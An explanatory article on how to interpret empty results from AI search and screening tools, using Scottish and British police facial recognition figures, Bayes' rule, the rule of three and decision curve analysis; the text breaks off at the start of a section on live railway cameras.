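# What it means when an AI search or screening tool mostly finds nothing

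## What counts as an empty result, and three ways to explain many of them

Many AI tools look for something, such as a face in a police database, a knife in a visitor's bag or the answer to a question. Many of them report nothing most of the time, and the people who buy, run or inspect them have to decide what that means. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025) found that about 98% of the face searches Police Scotland ran in 2023–24 produced no match or lead, and judged the technology to be of "limited overall effectiveness" to policing. But a good tool could produce the same result if most of the people it looked for weren't in the database, or if its users were careless.

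A police face search starts with a probe image, a photograph of an unknown person, such as a still from a shop camera. An officer uploads it, and software compares it with stored photographs and scores each one for similarity. The officer gets back a list of the closest faces, or no list. In Britain, the stored photographs are ones police took of people on arrest, according to the government factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025).

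### Five outputs that look alike

An empty result is an output in which a tool reports no match, finding or answer. A hit is an output with at least one match or finding, whether or not it is correct. Empty results arise in five different ways.

Often a tool finds nothing because there was nothing to find. A spell-checker that underlines nothing in a letter without spelling mistakes has worked correctly. The government's data release *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* reports that a camera at the Welsh port of Holyhead scanned 2,038 faces over three days that month, compared them with a watchlist of 1,942 entries and raised no alert. Perhaps nobody on the list sailed that week, but there would also have been no alert if the software had failed to match a listed passenger's face.

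The second possibility is that the right match was there but scored too low, as when a phone doesn't recognize its owner in sunglasses. Tools of this kind report only matches that score above a threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the software behind Britain's Police National Database. In searches where the right person's photograph was in the database, the software ranked that person first 99.9% of the time with no threshold. With the threshold at 0.90, it reported the right person 91.9% of the time. So in about 8 of every 100 such searches, the software ranked the right face first but an officer would have seen nothing.

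An empty result can also mean that the tool couldn't process the input. Search software may give no warning when this happens, or the warning may get lost in the records. In the laboratory's test, the software could not extract a usable face from one selfie among 3,513 photographs, and the testers counted this as a completed search that returned nobody. That is reasonable for a test, since an officer would be left without a name either way, but it treats a photograph that was never searched as one that had no match. An operator can sometimes fix the problem by marking the position of the eyes by hand and running the search again. The testers did this for 28 images whose first outcome looked odd.

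A chatbot asked for the birthday of an obscure local councillor may reply that it doesn't know. This is called abstention, which is when a model gives no answer because its confidence is too low. Abstention resembles a score below the threshold, but people can tell that "I don't know" describes the model, whereas "no match" sounds like a fact about the database.

The last explanation is that the search looked in the wrong place. A search of your phone won't find a photograph that exists only on an old laptop, however good the search is. Police searches have several gaps like this. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner notes that the Police National Database holds over 19 million custody photographs, but its face search covers 16 million of them. A software fault had left a sizeable portion of Scotland's own custody pictures from 2019 to 2024 too small or too compressed to search. Scottish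 officers also couldn't upload pictures of tattoos, though some other British forces could.

Whether there was nothing to find or the tool looked in the wrong place can depend on the question. Suppose police search their arrest photographs for the face of a burglar they have never arrested. An empty result is correct if the question is whether his face is among the photographs, but if they want to know who he is, an answer exists outside the collection the tool searches. The measures below all concern the narrower question of whether there is a match in the collection, because it is the only one on which it makes sense to mark the software right or wrong.

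### The basic measures, in 1,000 searches

Suppose police run 1,000 face searches, and in 100 of them the database contains a photograph of the person in the probe image. The 100 is an assumption, but the error rates are those the National Physical Laboratory measured with the threshold at 0.80.

| | Person is in the database | Person is not in the database | All searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool reports a match (hit) | 99 | 24 | 123 |
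| Tool reports nothing (empty result) | 1 | 876 | 877 |
| All searches | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

(The table treats the one missed person as an empty result. In practice a search can also miss the right face and list a wrong one.)

The base rate is the share of searched cases in which the thing sought is present, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Police can't work it out from their own records, because they don't know who is in the probe image. In other settings, the purpose of the search gives a rough idea of the base rate. NIST, the US standards institute, separates searches where the person is expected to be in the database, as at an office door, from searches where the person is presumed absent, as when a casino checks arrivals against a list of compulsive gamblers. Nearly every casino guest produces an empty result, but an empty result at the office door means that something has gone wrong or that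 a stranger is there.

Sensitivity, which computer scientists also call recall, is the share of cases with something to find in which the tool finds it, here 99 out of 100. The false-positive rate is the share of cases with nothing to find in which the tool reports a hit, here 24 out of 900, or 2.7%. Each rate uses only one column of the table, so neither changes when the base rate does.

The hit rate is the share of all searches that produce a hit, 123 in 1,000, and it mixes the two columns:

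hit rate = (base rate × sensitivity) + ((1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

With the numbers above, the hit rate is 0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.027, or about 12.3%. An organisation usually knows the hit rate but none of the three figures used to calculate it. A much worse tool could produce the same 123 hits if 246 of the 1,000 people were in the database and it found half of them without raising any false matches. The original tool could also produce a much lower hit rate with its sensitivity still at 99%. If only 10 of the 1,000 people were in the database, it would find nearly all 10 and add about 27 false matches, for a hit rate of 3.7%.

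Changing the threshold also changes the hit rate, even when the cases stay the same. At the laboratory's measured rates, a threshold of 0.90 would give 92 hits in the original 1,000 searches, all correct, and 908 empty results. A threshold of 0.70 would give 393 hits, but only 8 of the extra 301 would be correct. Someone who looked only at the hit rate would wrongly conclude that the tool had become four times as good.

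A hit rate is also hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a hit. In the table, a hit is any search in which the software reports a face. HMICFRS, the inspectorate of police in England and Wales, seems to have used roughly the same definition. It found that 74% of 291,341 British police searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. The Scottish figure of about 2% includes only matches and leads that remained after a person had reviewed them. The police forces and years also differ, but a gap this wide is probably due mostly to the different definitions of a hit.

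### A well-chosen threshold is not calibration

People often confuse calibration with thresholds, partly because both involve a number between 0 and 1. Calibration is how closely a tool's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. A threshold is a cut-off, and a good one balances missed cases against false hits in a way that suits the job.

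A face-match score of 0.80 does not mean there is an 80% chance that the two faces belong to the same person. In the table, 99 of the 123 hits above that score are right, which happens to be 80%. With only 10 people in the database, 10 out of 37 would be right, or 27%, even though the software would score faces in the same way. The National Physical Laboratory warns that scores depend on the algorithm, so a score of 0.80 on one product is not comparable to 0.80 on another.

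A tool can have a good threshold even if its scores are not calibrated at all. If every score and the threshold were halved, every search would return the same results, although the scores would mean something different. A perfectly calibrated tool can also have a threshold that is too high. If it reports only matches that are at least 99% likely to be right, it will leave out a suspect with a 90% chance of being the right man, and most detectives would want to hear about him.

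Calibration makes it easier to choose the threshold. If missing a true lead is nine times as bad as chasing a false one, then anything with more than a 10% chance of being right is worth reporting, and with calibrated scores the operator can set the threshold at 10%. Otherwise, someone has to find it by trial on cases with known answers, and those cases need to resemble the real ones. Scores can shift with image quality, as the laboratory points out, so a threshold that works on sharp photographs may need retuning for other uses, such as dim camera footage, where it might hide many true matches.

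### Three explanations and what each predicts

The Scottish review favoured the explanation of low value, meaning that the tool misses much of what is there or finds little that anyone can use. If so, the tool should fail many test cases with known answers. When a fingerprint or a confession later identifies the person in a probe image, that person's photograph should often turn out to have been in the database when the search was run. Better photographs or better-trained staff should not help much.

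Evidence already counts against part of this prediction. The government's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test reports that, at the setting police use, the software succeeded over 99% of the time when the person was in the database. But the test photographs were in focus and showed the whole face, whereas police often work with CCTV, dashcam or doorbell footage. The result makes it hard to blame the matching software for failures on good pictures, but the software could still be of little use on footage from a dark street.

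The opposite explanation, justified silence, is that most searches come back empty because there is nothing to find. If so, the tool should have high sensitivity on known cases, and rechecking a sample of the empty results should reveal few misses. The hit rate should also follow the base rate, so that with the same software at the same setting, searches for people who probably have an arrest record succeed more often than searches for anyone at all. Live scanning of crowds is the clearest candidate. The factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* gives an 89% chance of recognising somebody on the watchlist and, at worst, a 1 in 6,000 chance of a false alert with a watchlist of 10,000 images. Nearly everyone who walks past such a camera should produce no alert. Even if every empty result is correct, the tool may still be a poor use of police money.

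The third explanation is that operators use the tool clumsily or misuse it. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that the inspectors' auditors found users had uploaded blurred images or images with several faces, which made reliable matches less likely. Other operators may search for people on weak suspicion or for no proper reason. In either case, some users or forces should get far fewer hits than others who handle similar cases with the same software, and the search records should contain unusable pictures or missing reasons. Training, or a stricter rule about who may search and why, should raise the hit rate without a change to the software. The auditors' finding shows that poor use happens, but showing that it explains most empty results would require comparing the number of such uploads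 with the total number of empty results.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. An officer who runs searches on a hunch will mostly be looking for people who aren't in the database. The empty results will be correct and the software will pass any test, but the officer will still be misusing it. Because of how Scotland's unsearchable custody photographs were stored, even excellent software and careful operators will fail to recognise people the police have already photographed, so the system as a whole has low value. To tell such cases apart, a force needs to know how often its searches miss and what its officers are searching for. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found that Police Scotland had no figures on misses and did not audit its face searches, so nobody can say how much of the 98% each explanation accounts for.

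## How much an empty result proves, by probability theory

An empty result leaves some chance that the tool missed something. Readers can calculate that chance from the tool's sensitivity, its false-positive rate and the base rate.

Suppose a tool runs 10,000 searches, and the target is present in 200 of them (2%). With a sensitivity of 90%, the tool finds 180 targets and misses 20. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also reports 98 false hits in the other 9,800 searches and correctly returns nothing in 9,702. The tool therefore returns 9,722 empty results, of which 9,702, or 99.8%, are correct. This share is called the negative predictive value.

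Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, does the same sum for any tool:

negative predictive value = (1 − base rate) × (1 − false-positive rate) / [(1 − base rate) × (1 − false-positive rate) + base rate × (1 − sensitivity)]

The numerator is the share of all searches that correctly come back empty. The denominator adds the share that wrongly come back empty, so it covers every empty result.

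A figure of 99.8% sounds impressive, but 98% of the searches had nothing to find in the first place. To see what the tool contributed, it helps to separate its part from the base rate's. The tool's part is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio of an empty result = (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-positive rate)

The likelihood ratio is how often the tool returns nothing when there is something to find, divided by how often it returns nothing when there isn't. Here it is 0.10 / 0.99, or about 0.1. Multiplying the odds before the search by this ratio gives the odds after it. The odds that the thing was there start at 1 to 49 and fall to about 1 to 485. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0 would rule the thing out.

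The same tool's empty results mean very different things depending on where the odds start:

| Chance the thing is there, before the search | Chance after an empty result |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 9.2% |
| 90% | 48% |

If a face scanner at an office door fails to recognise someone who very probably works there, that person is about equally likely to be a stranger or an employee the scanner missed.

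Sensitivity matters far more than the false-positive rate when interpreting an empty result, as the textbook chapter *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* shows for medical tests. With a 10% false-positive rate, raising sensitivity from 90% to 99% lowers the likelihood ratio of an empty result from 0.11 to 0.011. With sensitivity at 90%, cutting the false-positive rate from 10% to 1% only lowers the ratio from 0.11 to 0.10. For hits, the false-positive rate usually matters more, because their likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. A buyer therefore learns almost nothing about whether to trust an empty result from a vendor's claim of very few false alarms.

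The formula also assumes that sensitivity is the same across groups of cases. The chapter warns that it may not be, since a test can be worse at detecting a disease in its early stages, when there are few other signs of it. Two empty results from the tool above would cut the odds by a factor of about 100 if they were independent. But if the first search failed because the photograph was blurred, the second will probably fail for the same reason, so its empty result adds almost no evidence.

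### Two tools with the same share of empty results

If a device instead picked 278 of the 10,000 searches at random and reported a hit for each, it would find about 6 of the 200 things by luck.

| | Working tool | Random device |
|---|---|---|
| Empty results | 9,722 | 9,722 |
| Hits | 278 | 278 |
| Correct hits | 180 | about 6 |
| Things missed | 20 | about 194 |
| Negative predictive value | 99.8% | 98.0% |
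| Likelihood ratio of an empty result | 0.10 | 1 |

The excellent tool and the random device both return nothing 97.2% of the time, so the share of empty results doesn't distinguish them. The negative predictive value isn't much help either unless you compare it with the share of cases that are negative to begin with, because even the random device's all-clears are correct 98% of the time.

Checking the hits would expose the random device quickly. Of 20 hits from the working tool, about 13 should be right, while 20 from the random device would probably include at most one right. But checking hits doesn't show how much a tool misses. Suppose the target had been present in 1,800 of the 10,000 searches instead of 200. A tool that found only a tenth of them and raised 98 false hits would also have 278 hits, 180 of them right, and 9,722 empty results. About one in six of those empty results would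 be wrong. To notice this, someone would have to know the base rate or check some of the empty results.

### What the base rate does to a fixed tool

Software that checks academic papers for made-up references is a real example. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well AI models and simpler programs could tell real references from fabricated or altered ones, using 2,526 references. On the main set, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 15.4% of the good ones.

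In that set, 54% of the references were bad, so by Bayes' rule about 87% of the model's flags were right. Real papers contain far fewer bad references. Kim and colleagues calculated that, with the same error rates, 71.6% of the model's flags would be right if 30% of references were bad, 10.7% if 2% were bad, and 2.9% if 0.5% were bad. At the lowest rate, there are so many good references that the 15.4% wrongly flagged far outnumber the correct flags.

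Unflagged references get more trustworthy as the base rate of bad references falls. With the same error rates, about 1 in 22 unflagged references would be bad at a base rate of 30%, and about 1 in 1,800 at 0.5%. People who rely on the tool's all-clears will therefore think it has improved, although anyone who reads only its flags will think it has become worse.

Nobody knows the base rate. The detection company GPTZero found fabricated references in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a large AI conference. That is about 1% of papers, but each paper has dozens of references, and most references in an affected paper may be genuine. The share of bad references among accepted papers could therefore be well below the 2% that the study treats as realistic, in which case the flags would be right even less often.

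The study also shows that a tool that flags fewer references isn't necessarily more reliable. Its simplest checker looks up only the DOI, a permanent identifier that many papers have. At a 2% base rate, it would return nothing for about 95% of references, compared with 83% for Claude Opus 4.7. Yet it catches only 21.8% of the bad references, and 9.4% of its flags are right, a slightly lower share than for Claude. An empty result from the DOI checker barely changes the odds that a reference is bad, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.82, compared with about 0.11 for Claude.

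### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which people often use to answer a failed search, is false if taken literally. Strevens (2008) sets out Sober's argument and replies to it in *Objective Evidence and Absence*.

The example is an expedition that digs for a fossil halfway in form between two species. The diggers are more likely to find one if the species share an ancestor than if they don't. Since the chances of finding one and not finding one add up to 100%, a common ancestor also makes finding nothing less likely. Finding nothing is therefore at least weak evidence against a common ancestor, unless finding the fossil wouldn't have been evidence either.

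Suppose the diggers had a 1% chance of finding the fossil if the creature existed, and no chance if it didn't. The likelihood ratio of finding nothing is then 0.99, so finding nothing is only very slight evidence that the creature didn't exist. Sober took the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to mean that absence of evidence is usually very weak evidence of absence. An empty result from a search tool is evidence that the thing is absent whenever the tool's sensitivity is higher than its false-positive rate, but it is strong evidence only when the tool would probably have found the thing if it were there.

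Strevens accepts the mathematics but proposes a different reading of the slogan. Everyone can agree that a failed dig is evidence against a creature's existence, but how strong that evidence is depends on the chance that the diggers would have missed a fossil of a creature that did exist. That chance depends on where the creature lived, how its remains were preserved and where the expedition dug, and experts will disagree about all of these. A find doesn't have this problem, because a creature that never existed leaves no fossils. Even people who disagree about the odds of a find will agree that it proves the creature existed. On this reading, the slogan means that a failed search isn't objective evidence, the kind that scientists with different starting opinions would weigh in the same way. Strevens admits that this conclusion is rather extreme, since no amount of fruitless searching would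 then count as scientific evidence unless the searchers had looked everywhere.

The objection is weaker for AI tools than for fossils, because people can measure how often a tool misses. A laboratory can run 1,000 face searches in which it knows the right answer, but fossil hunters have no comparable test. The objection still applies, though, because measurements disagree. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* lists 13 studies of how well CT scans detect the spread of lung cancer to the middle of the chest, with sensitivities from 29% to 95%. For a patient with a 50% chance of such a spread, a clear scan would lower the chance to about 7% according to one study, but raise it to about 61% according to the least favourable one, in which the scan did worse than random guessing. To interpret a clear scan, a doctor needs to know which study's patients resemble the hospital's own.

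A search can also miss because of gaps in the collection rather than faults in the software. A source's silence is informative only if the source would have reported the thing had it been true. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls this condition epistemic coverage, and *The epistemology of absence based inference* develops his account. A news junkie would have heard by now if the prime minister had resigned this morning, but their silence about a village council isn't evidence that nobody resigned from it. The custody photographs that the Police National Database's face search leaves out are a gap in coverage. If a suspect has one photograph in the database and it is equally likely to be any of those stored there, even perfect software would miss it about 16% of the time.

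Kim and colleagues let some models make up to five database lookups per reference. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, even though many real papers are missing from at least one database. With lookups, the false-positive rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose to 43%, about 3.4 times its rate without them.

The team then replaced the models with fixed rules applied to lookups in three databases. Flagging a reference if any of the three lacked it caught 83.5% of the bad references but also flagged 72.9% of the good ones, so such a flag was only about 1.15 times as likely for a bad reference as for a good one. Flagging only when all three lacked it cut the false flags to 4.9%, and such a flag was about five times as likely for a bad reference. But this rule caught only 25.1% of the bad references, partly because many of them paired a real title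 with the wrong authors or venue, and a title search will still find the real title.

A lookup that never ran also doesn't count as absence of evidence in Sober's sense. Strevens sets aside the case of an expedition whose truck broke down on the way to the fossil fields, because nobody would think its failure showed anything about fossils. Software can mistake a failed lookup for an empty result. During the citation study, the database Semantic Scholar rejected the team's access key. A checker that treated the rejected requests as "no record found" would label references as invented because of a login problem.

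There is also a practical reason to treat an empty result as evidence, even when its strength is unclear. Brewer, who studies reasoning in geology, argues that inferring absence from missing evidence is justified because it gives researchers a framework for investigating the other assumptions involved. For example, a detective who provisionally concludes that a burglar isn't in the database knows to check first whether the photograph was good enough and whether the search covered the right collection. This argument supports drawing the conclusion provisionally, but not treating it as settled.

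### What a run of zeros can rule out

Rechecking some of a tool's empty results by hand is one way to find out how often it misses. If someone rechecks 300 chosen at random and finds no misses, the true miss rate could still be above zero, because a small sample can easily contain none.

If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set that chance at 5% and solve for p:

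(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works well for samples of more than about 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They credit the statistician James Hanley, who had published it with Abby Lippman-Hand in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983).

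When the thing sought is rare, even a very low rate of misses among empty results can mean that the tool missed a large share of what there was to find. If 300 rechecks of empty results turn up no misses, the upper bound on that rate is 1%. The working tool above had 9,722 empty results, so it could have missed as many as 97 things. Since it found 180, its sensitivity could be as low as 65%. Showing that it missed no more than 20 would take almost 1,500 rechecks without a miss. A tool that really did miss 20 would probably fail that test, because a sample of that size should contain about three of them.

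It's also easy to apply the rule to the wrong rate. The Holyhead camera scanned 2,038 faces without an alert, so the rule gives an upper bound of about 1 alert per 680 faces in similar crowds. It doesn't limit how many listed people walked past unrecognised, because nobody rechecked the faces.

Some statisticians think the rule is wrong for making decisions because it gives a near-worst case rather than a best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. If ten sites each recheck 300 cases and find nothing, averaging their upper bounds still gives 1%, as though every site had been unlucky. Pooling the 3,000 cases gives an upper bound of 0.1%, if the sites are alike.

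*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends starting from what people already know about the rate and updating it with Bayes' rule, because "it is better to be candid than conservative". For software that has done well in laboratory tests, this would give a more sensible estimate than assuming that nobody knew anything before the rechecks. But the estimate is only as good as the earlier knowledge, so an inspector who suspects that a tool is bad may reasonably prefer the cruder bound, which doesn't depend on earlier beliefs about the tool.

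### When a result is worth having

An accurate result is useless if the person who receives it would have done the same thing without it. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* describes a man with typical angina, who has about a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. A normal result on an exercise test lowers this to 76%. Most doctors would start treatment at a much lower probability than that, so the result wouldn't change their decision.

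The chapter draws on the work of the doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, who reasoned that there is some probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating:

treatment threshold = C / (C + B)

C is the cost of treating a healthy person, and B is the benefit of treating an ill one. This threshold is for deciding when to act, and is different from a tool's score threshold. If a guard thinks finding one banned item is worth nine needless bag searches, the same formula gives a threshold of 10%.

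Suppose the 10,000 searches above are scans of bags at a stadium, and 200 of the bags contain something banned. Before the scan, each bag has a 2% chance of containing something banned, so a guard who opens bags only when the chance is at least 10% would open none of them. An empty result lowers the chance to 0.2%, and the guard lets the bag through, as would have happened without the scan. A hit raises the chance to 65%, and the guard opens the bag. All of the scanner's value comes from the 278 hits, but the other 9,722 scans were still worth running because nobody knew in advance which bags would produce a hit.

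If stadium managers consider a missed item much worse and set the threshold for opening a bag at 1%, guards without a scanner would open every bag. Hits now change nothing, because the guards would have opened those bags anyway. Although the scanner and bags are the same as before, the scanner's value now comes entirely from its empty results, which lower the chance from 2% to 0.2% and let people through without a search.

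Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out the range of starting probabilities in which a test is worth running. For this scanner and a 10% threshold, ignoring the cost of the scan, that range is about 0.12% to 52%. Below 0.12%, even a hit would leave the chance under 10%, so the guard should ignore the scanner. Above 52%, the chance would still be over 10% after an empty result, so the guard should open the bag anyway.

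Many AI tools produce a score, however, and users can choose the cut-off. Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that treating a test's accuracy as fixed therefore makes the range in which testing seems worthwhile too narrow and leads to too little testing. When banned items are very rare, a guard could raise a scanner's cut-off until a hit was useful evidence again. The scanner would catch fewer of the items and return even more empty results, but it might be worth using where it wasn't at the original setting.

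### Putting a number on it

The threshold approach tells a guard what to do with one bag. To compare whole tools, Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a measure that combines correct and false hits, using the threshold to decide how much a false hit should count. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, give the formula:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × pₜ / (1 − pₜ)

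Here n is the number of cases and pₜ is the threshold for acting. At a threshold of 10%, the last fraction is 1/9, so nine needless bag searches cancel out one banned item found. The working scanner finds 180 items and causes 98 needless searches, which is as good as finding 169 items with no needless searches. The other options come out like this, in items found per 10,000 bags:

| | Threshold 10% | Threshold 1% |
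|---|---|---|
| Working scanner | 169 | 179 |
| Random device | −25 | 3 |
| Open no bags | 0 | 0 |
| Open every bag | −889 | 101 |

A tool has to do better than both opening everything and opening nothing. The random device fails to do so at either threshold, even though it is silent exactly as often as the working scanner.

These figures leave out the burden of running the scanner, which can matter a lot when most scans find nothing. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest asking how many cases you would put through a perfect test to find one real case. Dividing 1 by that number gives the amount to subtract from the net benefit per case. At the 10% threshold, the working scanner breaks even when that number is about 59 bags. If the stadium would scan 500 bags to find one banned item, the scanner is well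 worth having. If scanning is so slow that the stadium would accept only 30, the scanner isn't worth having, even though its accuracy is fine.

### The value of a reliable all-clear

When the usual practice is to act on every case, the 2019 guide recommends counting the unnecessary actions a tool avoids. Its example is prostate biopsy, which doctors commonly offer to every man with a raised level of PSA, a protein in the blood. At a threshold of 10%, using a hypothetical prediction model was as good as sparing about 40 in every 100 men an unnecessary biopsy without missing any dangerous cancers.

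The same calculation works for the stadium with the 1% threshold. For every 10,000 bags, the scanner's empty results spare the guards 9,702 needless searches but let 20 banned items through. At that threshold, each missed item is as bad as 99 needless searches, so the 20 misses are as bad as 1,980. The empty results therefore save the equivalent of 7,722 searches overall. With the random device, about 194 items would get through, and the harm would be roughly twice the benefit of the searches avoided.

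Even after a good all-clear, the guards should still open every bag if missing an item is more than about 485 times as bad as a needless search, because a 0.2% chance that a cleared bag contains the item is then too high to accept. This would be sensible if they were looking for a bomb, but not if they were looking for a bottle of beer.

This also makes the citation checkers look more useful. Kim and colleagues conclude that false flags are the main obstacle to using them, since a person has to review each one, and at a 2% base rate only about one in nine flags from Claude Opus 4.7 is right. For a conference that currently checks no references, that is a lot of new work. But an editor who now checks all 10,000 references in a batch of papers by hand could use the model to check only about 1,690 and still catch 181 of the 200 bad ones, if the editor made no mistakes. The other 8,310 would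 go unchecked, and about 19 of them would be bad.

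## What hit counts from police face searches show

About 98% of Scottish police face searches produce nothing, based on hit counts in a March 2025 joint review by the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner and HMICS, the Scottish police inspectorate. In 2023–24, Police Scotland searched 3,813 probe images against the Police National Database and got 57 matches. It also searched 193 against the Child Abuse Image Database, a library of illegal images that police use to identify victims and abusers, and got 24 matches. In total, 81 of the 4,006 searches, or 2.0%, gave a lead.

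Adding the two counts together hides the fact that only 1.5% of searches on the national database gave a lead, compared with 12.4% on the child abuse database. One likely reason is that pictures of the same child can turn up in several investigations, so a search there is more likely to give a lead. The child abuse database also checks for matching faces whenever police load a new case, while the national database doesn't keep unmatched faces for later. But the two use software from different companies, so better software could explain part of the difference.

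### What the Scottish reviewers counted

The review is unclear about what counted as a match. In their summary, the reviewers write that about 98% of searches "fail to produce any potential matches", and elsewhere they use "potential matches" for the faces the software lists. Taken literally, this means officers got an empty list about 98% of the time. But in the chapter with the data, the reviewers call the 57 "positive matches", and in a footnote, "matches/leads".

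The 24 cases for the child abuse database are defined as ones in which a person looked at the match and confirmed it. The case studies suggest that "positive match" means something similar for the national database. In one, a customer hit a door steward over the head with a bottle. Officers searched the database with a CCTV still and got a positive match with a man whom Northumbria's police had once photographed. The steward then picked him out of a book of 12 photographs.

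So the 2% almost certainly includes only leads that survived human review, and the summary is misworded. The reviewers' description of the software supports this reading. It can list up to 50 faces, some of which look nothing like the person in the probe image. In their example, the software matches an older bald white man with a young black woman who has a full head of hair, because the distances between their facial features are similar. An officer would immediately dismiss that match, and the search would end without a lead even though the software had returned a face.

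The 57 matches are also a minimum. The bureau that runs these searches gets monthly counts of them, but nobody tracks their outcomes, and the reviewers say only that they "found evidence of" 57 matches. If a detective got a name from a search, made an arrest and never reported back, that search may be among the 98%.

The denominator is also a problem, because it counts 3,813 probe images rather than suspects. Officers can submit up to 50 images at once, and might reasonably try several stills of the same man in case one is clearer. If they used an average of three images per suspect, the 3,813 images would show 1,271 people, and 57 leads would be a success rate of 4.5% per person. Three is a guess, but any average above one makes the success rate per image lower than the rate per suspect.

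### Whether the count supports a verdict of low value

The Commissioner concluded from the 98% that face search is of limited effectiveness. But the reviewers also list what Police Scotland doesn't know about its searches, including how many identifications lead to arrests and how often the matches are wrong. Without such data, they write, "it is not possible to assess the reliability, effectiveness, and fairness" of face search on the national database. That is hard to reconcile with the Commissioner's conclusion. The count does support the narrower claim that few searches led to a recorded match.

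The reviewers' most concrete explanation for missed matches is a software fault that left many Scottish custody photographs from 2019 to 2024 unsearchable. The fault is serious, but it probably hid fewer than half of the possible leads, because some people also have an older photograph on file. One of the review's successes matched a picture that was 27 years old. Even if the fault had hidden half of the leads, fixing it would only double the number found, to about 3% of searches. Fixing it would raise that figure to 20% only if the fault had hidden more than nine in ten leads.

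Scottish officers also don't seem to search more freely than others. Police Scotland ran one search for every 79 recorded crimes, compared with one for every 30 at London's Metropolitan Police. A force that searches rarely might be expected to pick its most promising cases and get more hits per search. The review has no hit counts for the other forces, so it doesn't show whether 1.5% is unusually low.

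Even if the hit rate is low, the tool could still be useful. The reviewers note that face search can have "high qualitative value" in some serious crimes, and the 57 leads amount to about one a week. The match with the 27-year-old photograph identified a man who had sexually assaulted a tourist in Glasgow. Another match identified a member of a gang that had abducted and tortured two people. At 67 searches per lead, if each search took 15 minutes, a lead would require about 17 hours of staff time. That is very little for an abduction but may be too much for a shoplifting, and the leads included both.

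The Commissioner and the inspectorate were also worried that Police Scotland searched the child abuse database too little. They evidently didn't see finding nothing seven times out of eight as a reason to use the tool less.

### From 2% to 74%

By contrast, the 74% that CaraComp reports from HMICFRS for British police searches appears to measure what the software returned, before anyone judged whether the faces were correct matches.

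To see how much of the gap comes from counting differently, we can estimate what the Scottish rate would have been if the reviewers had counted software candidates. The table uses the error rates that the National Physical Laboratory measured at two thresholds.

| Share of people sought who are in the database | Searches that return a face, threshold 0.80 | Searches that return a face, threshold 0.70 |
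|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 4% | 34% |
| 10% | 12% | 39% |
| 50% | 51% | 66% |
| 74% | 74% | 82% |

The first row roughly matches the Scottish case if there were no leads to find beyond the 57. Counting candidates instead of leads would have raised the hit rate from 1.5% to 4% at the stricter threshold and to 34% at the looser one. So at the laboratory's error rates, different definitions of a hit account for less than half of the gap.

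False matches could explain the whole result if the software listed somebody in about 74% of the searches for people who weren't in the database. That rate is far higher than the laboratory measured, but it is possible. The laboratory used clear photographs, and the software may behave differently on a dim still from a shop camera. A larger database also contains more lookalikes. And software that offers a young woman as a match for an old man is using a loose standard for a match.

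In the last row, at the other extreme, the software is nearly always right and three-quarters of the people police search for are in the database. If so, Police Scotland, which searches the same national database, should have found far more than 57 of the people it searched for. Its low count would then mean that either its cases are very different from other forces' or most of its leads went unrecorded.

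If Scottish searches did return a face 74% of the time, about 2,820 of them would have given officers a candidate to review, and only one in 50 of those would have produced a recorded lead. Many of the rest would have returned only wrong candidates. Police Scotland tells its operators to ignore the software's similarity scores and use their own judgement, but has no standard procedure for doing so, so officers may have rejected some correct matches. Other searches may have produced leads that nobody recorded.

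Most of the gap is therefore probably due to the definition of a hit and to poor record-keeping, although it's impossible to say how much each contributed. It would help a lot to know how many of the 3,813 searches returned no face at all. If about a quarter did, the software in Scotland was working as it does elsewhere. If nearly all did, the summary's wording was right, and something was badly wrong with the photographs or the settings.

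Neither rate is a good target for a police force. The number of candidates depends on the match threshold. After a stricter threshold was set on the national database, forces complained of "results of limited benefit", according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Leads are closer to what police want, but counting them depends on officers reporting back.

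### Half a million faces on the railway

Live cameras, which compare passers-by with a watchlist, avoid some of these problems. A hit alerts nearby officers, who can stop the person and check who it is, so they usually find out within minutes whether the hit was right.

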